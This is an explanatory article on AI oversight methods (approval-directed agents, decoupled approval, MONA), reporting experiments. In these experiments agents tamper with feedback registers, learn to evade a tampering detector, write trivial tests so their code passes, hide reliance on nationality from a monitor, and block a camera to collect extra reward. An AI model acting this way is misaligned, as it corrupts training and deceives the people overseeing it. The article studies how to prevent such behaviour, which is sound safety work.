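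Christiano also expects many mistakes to do little damage. If an apathetic overseer rated actions superficially, the agent would work carelessly, but it wouldn't pursue a distorted version of her values against her will. She would soon notice the careless work, unless she had approved actions that hid it. This is plausible for an agent that copies her carelessness, but less so for one that searches hard for actions she would carelessly approve.

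### Doing better than the overseer could alone

Christiano accepts that the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits how good the agent's decisions can be, because an action has to look good to both. In chess, the agent plays the moves that the overseer thinks are good, which may not actually be good. If it always knew exactly what she would say, it would be doing what she told it.

Such an agent could still be useful because the overseer doesn't have to do the rating herself. One person can oversee many agents that predict her ratings, and they can predict the ratings she would give after hours of thought with the help of powerful computers and a team of assistants. Christiano later used the term act-based for such agents, which follow people's short-term preferences about what to do next. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, a forum post, illustrates the idea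 with the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many continuations.

Christiano also proposes that the overseer judge each step of the agent's thinking. A person who can't find the best chess move may, given enough time, be able to tell which line of play a program should examine next. If the program followed her judgment on billions of such choices, it could play far better than she does.

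*Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to choose these internal steps. The agent could take whichever step leads to the highest V(a) for its final action, or each step i could have its own rating, Vᵢ. Christiano prefers separate ratings where they are feasible. If the agent chooses every step to raise the final rating, it has a reason to look for actions the overseer would overrate. With separate ratings, it would first have to take a step such as "look for something she will misunderstand", which she would rate badly.

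But approval can't govern every step. A program can't check whether the overseer would approve each time it moves a number in memory, because checking also involves moving numbers. At some point it has to rely on ordinary code and rules of thumb. Christiano concedes that it is a problem if a process below that point pursues its own goals.

He proposes strengthening the overseer through bootstrapping, where she uses the agent itself as an assistant. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, written later in December 2014, an action's rating is the one she would give if the agent asked her about it instead of acting. While she considers her answer, she can consult another copy of the agent. That copy also takes the actions she would rate highest, and she can get help judging those actions too.

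At the start of training, the agent would ask the overseer to rate a random sample of the actions it proposes, and a model would learn from her answers. At one question per hundred actions, 50,000 actions would yield 500 ratings. As the agent improves, it would help her give better ratings, which would in turn train a better agent.

This idea developed into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In amplification, the overseer solves problems with the help of several machine-learned assistants, and distillation then trains a new agent to do what this team would do. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains that IDA could achieve no more than an overseer could by delegating to copies of herself. When the overseer is human, researchers call this imagined hierarchy of copies HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

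Bootstrapping can fail if an early assistant misleads the overseer, since its errors then affect the ratings that train the next one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that the first AI systems have to be good enough to begin with, but not perfectly aligned or wise, because they can help improve their successors. Byrnes doubts that any of the IDA algorithms would work very well, but thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may be worth saving without them.

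### Objections that hold even if the agent predicts her perfectly

Some objections concern the definition itself. Better training can't resolve them, because they apply even to an agent that knows exactly how its overseer would rate each action.

One problem is that the overseer may not understand the action. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is deliberate nonsense, and the overseer can no more judge the plan than the reader can. So even if the AI predicted her rating accurately, it would not learn whether the plan is good.

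Christiano replies that the overseer doesn't need to understand why an action works if she can see from experience that it does. She can also ask AI assistants to explain what the agent knows. But experience is a poor guide to actions that nobody has tried, and an agent may have absorbed patterns from its training that it can't put into words. *Abstract approval-direction* leaves open whether AI assistants can bring the overseer up to the agent's level of understanding. If they can't, she has to choose between rejecting many useful actions and approving actions she can't assess.

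Another objection is that the overseer may misunderstand an action. An agent that searches through enough possible actions may find one whose description persuades her to give it a high rating it doesn't deserve. Christiano acknowledges that just viewing such an action could distort her judgment, and that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that cites his 2014 essay, also says that a very powerful agent could exploit approval, although short-sighted training leaves it much less scope to do so.

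The risk depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. A robot that can only move in four directions has little chance of deceiving anyone with one move, but an agent whose action is a three-paragraph message has far more options. Rating the agent's internal steps separately could also reduce the risk by steering its search away from misleading messages before it finds one.

The meaning of "upon reflection" is also somewhat unclear. Thinking for a very long time could change the overseer's priorities, or even convince her that she is living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers a modest definition, such as what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions. This makes the standard clearer but limits how difficult a question she can consider.

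### Objections that depend on training

The ratings in the definition are hypothetical, so the designer can't observe them. Christiano considers three ways to specify them. A system that understood ordinary language could be asked what the overseer would say after a few hours of reflection. A system that worked only with exact mathematics would need a formal definition of that reflection, and Christiano is hesitant about the definitions he has suggested. A system that learned only from examples would need ratings the overseer had actually given.

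Christiano came to prefer learning from examples because researchers could start building such systems with existing methods. But the overseer then has to actually do the thinking, perhaps for as long as a week and with AI help. If a designer collects only ten-second ratings, the model learns to predict ten-second ratings, whatever the designer intended. People also couldn't rate every plan an agent considers. Byrnes points out that even one person considers millions of plans a year, so the agent has to rely on a learned substitute for the overseer, which will sometimes be wrong.

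Searching for the highest predicted rating makes these errors matter more. Suppose the real ratings of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts them perfectly. But for one action in 10,000, the model predicts a rating of +10 when the overseer would give −10. The agent considers some randomly chosen actions and takes the one with the highest predicted rating.

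| Actions considered | Chance that at least one fools the model | Average real rating of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −4.9 |

Searching over more actions helps at first but eventually does harm, and the benefit grows slowly. A calculation in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the best of N draws from a bell curve like this one averages at most √(2 log N). Searching 10,000 actions instead of 1,000 improves the best ordinary action by only about 0.6, but makes an action that fools the model more than six times as likely to appear.

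Developers do something similar with best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this choice is optimal if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, so any harm must come from ranking errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, warns that a larger N can make such errors easier to exploit. The danger is greatest when good answers are rare. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that if the number of good answers stays the same, adding bad ones can only raise the chance of accepting a bad one.

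Moderate searches can do little harm. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on image generation. Across 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 images per prompt. On the hard prompts, it rose until about 120 images and then stayed flat up to 128. Accuracy fell within the first 32 images for only one group of prompts, where it peaked at 20 images and then dropped 0.6 points. But an AI agent that planned well could search far more than 128 options, and do so deliberately instead of drawing at random.

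A designer can improve the judge or weaken the search. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that a stronger evaluator choosing from fewer answers can do better than a weaker one choosing from many, though the stronger evaluator helps little when there are only one or two answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead recommends pessimistic selection, which marks down answers whose scores are uncertain.

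The Google DeepMind paper also describes quantilizers, which choose at random from a top percentage of actions. If the agent in the example chose from the top 1%, only about 1% of its choices would fool the model, however many actions it considered, and its choices would have an average real rating of about 2.5. The method works only if harmful actions are rare among those the agent considers. According to the paper, most such methods are untested in frontier systems, except for MONA's.

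Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection to Christiano's argument that an agent needs only a vague understanding of people to know that its overseer wouldn't approve of it killing her. As Christiano summarizes the objection, a model might predict ratings by assuming that people approve of whatever maximizes some measure of utility. It could fit everyday cases well but have slightly wrong values or a wrong theory of decision-making. In an unfamiliar case, it might then predict approval for something catastrophic, such as killing the users, because that would maximize utility under its mistaken theory.

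Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would say. People have discussed such errors in advance and said they don't want machines to take irreversible actions without asking. A model needs only to learn that a person who says something would be a catastrophic mistake would probably disapprove of it. It also doesn't have to predict every strange case correctly. It may be enough for the model to detect that its hypotheses conflict, so that the agent asks her. He also doubts that a simple theory of utility maximization would predict human decisions well enough for a model to settle on it.

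This dispute concerns what a model learns from limited data, because a perfect predictor wouldn't make the mistake. The reply is convincing for a model that has learned a lot about how people talk and reason, but less so for one that has learned only from ratings of routine actions. The reply also assumes the agent doesn't search for the rare cases where the model is confidently wrong.

Christiano considers how hard these judgments are to learn an empirical question. Yudkowsky worries that researchers may not get the answer in time. A small system might appear to understand approval perfectly because its tests resemble its training, and its misunderstanding might become visible only once it is powerful enough to act on it.

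## Keeping an action from altering its own rating

Even if an overseer judges every action well, the agent's action may change her rating before it reaches the agent. A personal assistant could shift its user's tastes towards things that are easy to supply, or disturb the system that records her ratings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. The term excludes cases where an agent merely exploits a badly chosen reward.

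An agent that plans ahead has a reason to tamper with its ratings, because one act could raise all the later ones. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 removes the benefit of raising later ratings. But the agent normally receives the rating for an action after taking it, so an action that inflates ratings can also inflate its own.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe the reported rating as the overseer's honest rating δ(s, a) plus a shift c, which depends on the state that the action leads to. An ordinary learner with a γ of 0 then comes to prefer the action with the highest value of

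δ(s, a) + (the average c after taking a)

Suppose tampering deserves a rating one point lower than the best action and has a 20% chance of working. The agent will then prefer tampering if success would raise the rating by more than 5 points. Farquhar and colleagues similarly conclude that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action.

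### Carrying out one action and asking about another

One remedy is for the agent to describe each action to the overseer and wait for her rating before it acts. An action can't corrupt a rating that she has already given. But she would have to answer before every step, which is impractical for an agent that acts several times a second.

Decoupled approval gives similar protection and lets her answer later. It builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents, and each step of training goes as follows:

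1. The policy draws two actions independently, a and k, using the same probabilities for both.
2. The agent carries out a.
3. The overseer rates k as an action in the situation the agent was in.
4. Her rating reaches the agent, along with any shift that a has caused.
5. The learning algorithm uses this rating to make k more or less likely. It does not reinforce a.

The two draws will sometimes be the same action, but only by chance. A tampering action can still inflate ratings, but it can't direct the inflated ratings to itself.

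### Why the shift cancels out

Suppose the robot that tends the roses can either water them or interfere with its ratings. Watering deserves a rating of 1. Interfering deserves 0, but it raises every rating reported on that step by 10. The robot currently chooses each option half the time.

Ignoring step size, a policy-gradient update like COACH's raises watering's score by 0.5f when watering gets a rating of f, and lowers it by 0.5f when interfering does. In the ordinary version, the robot gets a rating for whatever it has just done. Watering gets a rating of 1, which raises watering's score by 0.5, while interfering gets a 10, which lowers it by 5. The average change is −2.25, so the robot learns to interfere even though its γ is 0.

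In the decoupled version, there are four equally likely cases:

| Robot carries out | Overseer rates | Reported rating | Change in watering's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering | Watering | 1 | +0.5 |
| Watering | Interfering | 0 | 0 |
| Interfering | Watering | 11 | +5.5 |
| Interfering | Interfering | 10 | −5 |

The average change is now +0.25, the same as if no action could affect the ratings. When the robot interferes, the extra 10 points help watering as often as they hurt it.

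This also works when the actions aren't equally likely. If the robot interferes 90% of the time, most questions are about interfering, but each inflated answer to those questions lowers watering's score by only 1. Inflated answers about watering are rarer, and each raises its score by 9.9. The average change is +0.09, again the same as with honest ratings.

In general, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

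The gradient ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The shift c depends on a, and the robot drew a and k independently, so the average of c times the gradient equals the product of their averages. The gradient's average is zero, so the shift cancels. This is also why COACH can tolerate a teacher who is more generous on some tiles than others. In the ordinary algorithm, k is the same action as a, so c and the gradient are not independent and the shift doesn't cancel.

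The cancellation holds only on average. A single update can be far off, so tampering still adds noise and may slow learning. The result also covers only the direction of the update, and Uesato and colleagues could not prove that a neural network trained this way would reach the best policy.

### A further correction for learned values

Uesato and colleagues also made a version of Q-learning that stores an estimated rating for each action and moves the estimate for k towards the reported rating. Drawing the two actions independently isn't enough here, because the policy changes during training and influences both draws.

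Suppose the robot interferes 90% of the time in one period and waters 90% of the time in another period of equal length. The table shows the average reported rating for each action.

| Action rated | While mostly interfering | While mostly watering | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Interfering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Watering is rated higher than interfering in both periods, but interfering is rated much higher overall. This is because most of the questions about interfering are asked in the period when the robot is also interfering, and ratings from that period include the extra 10 points.

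To correct this, the algorithm divides the step size by the probability of asking about k, so rarer questions lead to larger updates. Both periods then count equally for both actions. The averages become 6 for watering and 5 for interfering, which restores the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with this correction, differences between the estimates converge to differences between the honest ratings if the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action.

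They ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting values on a problem with the same ratings of 1 and 0 and the same shift of 10. The corrected version favored the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Only 15 runs did so without the correction, and none did with ordinary approval-based Q-learning. The decoupled policy-gradient method met the same standard in 95 runs, and the ordinary policy-gradient method met it in none. In the five runs where the decoupled policy-gradient method failed, the agent started with such a strong preference for interfering that it explored too little to learn otherwise.

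### Tests in a world where ratings are objects

Most simulators deliver feedback through a channel that the agent can't touch, so researchers can't use them to study tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator that stores feedback in physical objects called registers. A register can be a pair of blocks, with the distance between them representing the value of the feedback. An agent that disturbs the blocks changes the feedback it receives, but the researchers score it on the true reward.

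In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode, so the best plan is to take the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues simulated the overseer with a network that had learned the task from secure rewards. They counted an episode as tampering if the reported feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

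| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, learning from reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
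| Far-sighted, trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with secure rewards had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs the registers by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came from replacing far-sighted learning with short-sighted learning from approval, before any decoupling. The ordinary approval agents tampered when their route to the apples took them past a register, but they did not seek registers out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The figures average only two training runs, but tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the fall from 18% to 6% is probably real. The rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to mean much.

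The penalized agent shows why detecting tampering may not be enough. Its detector had caught every tampering episode when the researchers tested it on a separate agent. But the penalized agent eventually learned to tamper without triggering the detector, and did so in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with decoupling, so that training at least doesn't encourage any tampering the detector misses.

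In a second task, where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, decoupling made no clear difference. All the approval-based agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the far-sighted agent. The simulated overseer in this task had learned to avoid tampering, while the one in the apple task ignored it. An overseer who recognizes tampering may make decoupling unnecessary in some tasks.

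Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the shifts were larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of its overseer's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

### When the shift depends on the question

The proof assumes that a tampering action shifts the rating by the same amount whichever action the overseer is rating. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. If the action replaced every rating with the same number, the reports would contain no information to learn from. The assumption also fails for what they call a self-aggrandizing action, which raises the ratings for questions about itself.

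Suppose interfering adds 10 points only when the overseer is rating interfering. If the robot interferes half the time, the average change in watering's score is now −1, so decoupling fails. But the inflated rating appears only when both draws land on interfering. If the robot interferes with probability q, the average change is

q(1 − q)(1 − 10q)

This is positive whenever q is below 10%, so a robot that rarely interferes will on average learn to interfere even less. The ordinary update favors interfering at any q between 0 and 1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can work under weaker assumptions if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, and that this may explain why it worked in the simulator, where their assumption doesn't strictly hold. They leave a proof to future work.

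A more serious exception is a persuasive description that misleads the overseer. Decoupling doesn't protect against this, because the error comes from the question itself, regardless of what the agent has done.

### Judging actions that nobody took

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a paper on training language models to reason, contrasts rating a system's individual actions with rating the user's overall satisfaction. An action that changes the user's later preferences may raise her later satisfaction, but it does not raise its own rating. The paper calls decoupled algorithms "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback" because they keep the feedback from depending directly on outcomes.

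The overseer therefore has to judge an action without seeing its results. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder than judging what the agent did, since she has to imagine what would have followed. People also find it more natural to judge an action such as "go to the kitchen" than a command to a single motor. The simulated overseer didn't face these difficulties because it came from a network that could already do the task, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge actions this way.

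Rohin Shah, reviewing the method in the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of an assistant that could rewrite the file containing its user's satisfaction ratings. When asked about this, the user only has to notice that rewriting the file wouldn't help her. She doesn't have to recognize it as tampering or realize that it would corrupt the training.

Decoupling does not correct the human overseer's honest mistakes, so the policy still learns them. Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on simulated continuations of an episode can bring back reward hacking.

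### Tampering without a motive

Decoupled approval stops training from rewarding tampering, but it doesn't prevent tampering. Shah points out that the simulator resets after every episode, which undoes any damage to the registers. In the real world, the first accidental act of tampering might corrupt the feedback permanently, even if the algorithm didn't reinforce it. He considers the method better suited to cases where each act does only slight harm. He also suggests that a future system that reasons about its incentives might never tamper, whereas current systems mostly learn about an action by trying it.

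*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a wider family of methods. In these methods, the agent counts the effects of an action except those that pass through some sensitive part of the world, such as a person's preferences. To exclude those effects, the designer sets the sensitive part to what it would have been under some default behavior. In decoupled approval, the sensitive part is the feedback mechanism and the default is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

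They tested other members of this family in a simulation of content recommendation, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to influence users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the agent's ordinary behavior is unlikely to do harm by accident.

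More recent work tries to protect learners that plan ahead. Before an agent learns from an experience, the method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) forecasts how the agent would behave after training with and without that experience. It scores both forecasts using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If including the experience gives the lower score, the agent discards it.

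In four grid worlds and three simulated movement tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simpler agent, which used a fixed reward model learned from clean data, did as well in five of the seven tasks, so the check was essential in only some of them. The method doesn't require an overseer to rate actions the agent didn't take, but it needs initial experience free of reward hacking. If the agent's reward model already overvalues a shortcut, the check may let it through.

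## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

Decoupled approval keeps an action from inflating its own rating, but an agent can also earn undeserved ratings through several steps that each look harmless. Suppose the owner of the roses asks her robot on Monday to list the week's jobs, and on Friday rates the robot by how much of the list it has done. The robot could list only a few easy jobs. Each would be worth doing, and the robot would finish them all by Friday, but the roses would have had little care.

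MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims to keep agents from learning plans like this. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough, as when a chatbot gets a good rating by agreeing with whatever its user believes. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The robot's plan is multi-step because the easy list on Monday brings no extra reward until Friday.

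Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This becomes harder as the number of steps grows, because there are more sequences to check, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and the agent may reach situations nobody has seen. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, top players at first thought one of its best moves was a blunder. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But if the reward is imperfect, a strange strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

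Adding a detector to the reward can make matters worse. In the apple task, the penalized agent learned to tamper without triggering its detector. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that emails ransomware and learns to compress the code to evade a scan after its developers penalize it for what the scan finds. MONA instead tries to remove the agent's incentive to learn such a plan, whether or not anyone could detect it.

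### The two objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for the steps that follow. MONA favors the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues collect complete attempts at a task, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and apply a standard learning algorithm. Because the steps are separated, rewards from later steps don't affect the training of earlier ones.

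To see the difference, suppose the owner rates the robot's list on Monday and the week's work on Friday, and γ is 1.

| List | Monday's rating | Friday's rating | What ordinary training counts on Monday | What MONA counts on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The owner gives the same ratings in both cases, but ordinary training teaches the robot to write the easy list and MONA teaches it to write the thorough one. MONA works even if she doesn't notice that the easy list is a trick, as long as she thinks the thorough one is slightly better.

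How well a MONA agent performs depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results for approval equal to the expected value of the next state, meaning the return that some policy would collect from there. If that policy is optimal, the MONA agent's behavior is also optimal. If the policy belongs to an imperfect expert, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. The agent can do better because the immediate reward plus this approval equals the expert's Q-value for the action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, while the expert may not.

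### Which parts of the future each agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument about incentives precise with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow wherever one thing affects another. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could do better on its objective by controlling that quantity. Everitt and others had earlier proved that, in a diagram with a single decision, this incentive exists if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the agent's objective.

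In the diagram, the action at step i affects the state sᵢ, which affects the next state, and so on until the last state, s_T. Each state affects the reward at its own step. An ordinary agent optimizes for all these rewards. Because a path runs from its present action through each of these states to a reward, the agent has a control incentive over every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T.

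A MONA agent optimizes only the immediate reward and the approval at step i. Its action can still affect later states, but no path leads from those states to either quantity. The agent therefore has a control incentive over sᵢ, the immediate reward, and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, including by making its present action look better than it is. The proof also assumes that later states do not affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, those states do affect it, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

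### Tests that are too easy to fail

The first of three experiments resembles the robot's list. Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solve small Python problems by first writing ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then writing code to pass them. The setup represents future tasks in which people rely partly on an agent to tell them how to evaluate its work.

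A fixed copy of the same model rated each test on whether the input was valid and the output correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem well. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The test ratings counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the tests.

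Under ordinary training, the measured reward rose above MONA's, but the code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's code did better. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this strategy.

Samples of the agents' work show how the strategy developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer mistakes. When asked to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a text, the MONA agent tested its function on sentences, single letters and blank spaces, while the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

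That trick saved the ordinary agent eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for long code probably strengthened this behavior.

MONA helped here by not pushing the agent towards easy tests, but its rewards gave the agent no reason to write thorough ones, since the ratings ignored coverage. The setup was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They think this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

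The agent could also cheat in a single step by writing code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. MONA would not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, so it is worthwhile to turn the problem of multi-step hacking into one of single-step hacking.

Some evidence for this comes from programming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents can easily cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests or editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was very good at detecting unambiguous cheating, and separate tests improved detection only slightly. This supports the argument when cheating is obvious, but persuasive bad advice may be much harder to recognize.

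### Loan decisions with a biased record

In the second experiment, an agent reviewed made-up applications for a $5,000 loan. In the first step, it saw the whole application and wrote a summary. In the second step, it accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, but they set up the data so that using nationality was rewarded.

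They generated each applicant's income and expenses, and labeled the application "accept" if income exceeded expenses. They then reversed a random 30% of the labels, and made every applicant whose final label was "accept" Welsh and the rest English. An agent earned +1 for matching the label and −1 otherwise. Nationality predicted every label, so an agent that used it could average 1. Cash flow predicted only 70% of them, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

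A monitor, another copy of Gemini, penalized each summary by up to 1, depending on how much it discussed or alluded to nationality. Both kinds of agent avoided the penalty almost entirely, with averages below 0.002.

Across five runs with each method, the MONA agents scored roughly 0.4, the best possible score without using nationality. The agents with ordinary training scored higher, which suggested that they were using nationality despite the monitor. To check, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on each application while keeping everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores didn't change.

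The monitor's penalty is a rating of the first step, and both kinds of agent learned from it to produce summaries that the monitor accepted. Only the agents with ordinary training also learned to make the summary serve the later decision in a way the monitor missed.

### Two boxes and a camera

The third experiment used a grid world, where the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent looked. On a four-by-four board, the agent can push two boxes into a hole. It earns +1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 on every other step. The designers want it to push in only one. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in.

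Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that solves the task as intended and used the value of each state under that policy as the overseer's approval. Suppose the agent can push one box into the hole in 10 steps, for a return of 0.91, or block the camera and push in both boxes in 25 steps, for a return of 1.77. An ordinary agent blocks the camera because the return is higher. A MONA agent compares only the reward plus approval for each possible next move. A step towards the intended finish is worth 0.91 (−0.01 reward plus 0.92 approval). If a step towards the camera leaves the agent 11 steps from the intended finish, it is worth 0.89 (−0.01 plus 0.90), so the agent heads for the hole.

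With perfect approval, an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, agents increasingly learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer with poor foresight. The more noise they added, the further ahead the agent had to look to solve the task. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well and did not block the camera. An overseer can therefore be wrong about many actions and still guide an agent safely, at least if her errors are random. Errors that consistently favor the same bad action would be more dangerous, and adding random noise can't show their effects.

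A further test removed the approval completely. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it hacked its reward less than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits MONA's design, in which safety comes from the short horizon and competence from the approval.

They also trained neural networks in the grid world using PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with ten runs of each kind. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

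| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA might have worked only because the agents never came across the trick. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, it stopped doing this and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. Three runs gave similar results.

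They also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes. Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce every multi-step hack that would increase reward, and in the three successful experiments the designers had deliberately made one available.

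### Why the source of approval matters

A designer might try to improve the overseer's foresight by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested one way to do this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that did not learn during training made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimized one step at a time and could not cooperate with its future self.

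The multi-step hack came back when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to base its decisions on nationality, again without the frozen model having to learn anything. The agent still had an incentive to set up the frozen model's next step, though it had none to set up its own.

Approval in MONA therefore has to depend on whether the action seems good to the overseer, and not on what happens after it. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

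| How the overseer arrives at her approval | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself and whether the action would help | The agent can only learn steps in plans that she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | The agent can only learn actions whose usefulness she can see |
| She relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without telling her that the agent doesn't deserve it |
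| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | The action may steer her into completing a hack without realizing it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she judges the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and she calculates approval from its rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

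They expect that an overseer's own prediction of how useful an action will be is often the right choice, and they used this kind of approval in the two main language-model experiments. It is less restrictive than asking how she would finish the task, because people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have produced.

In a prediction market, traders bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a forecast. If the loan agent's overseer used one, the traders would have a reason to predict the agent's score correctly but no reason to mention that the agent got that score by using nationality. The overseer would then approve of the hack without understanding it.

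Using a simulator for the whole task gives up most of MONA's benefits, but the agent still can't learn to exploit anything in the real world that the simulator leaves out.

An overseer could spend weeks researching a single action before deciding whether to approve it, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. She could also ask the agent to explain why the action is a good idea. Its explanation may help her see the value of an unfamiliar plan, but it also gives the agent another way to persuade her of something false.

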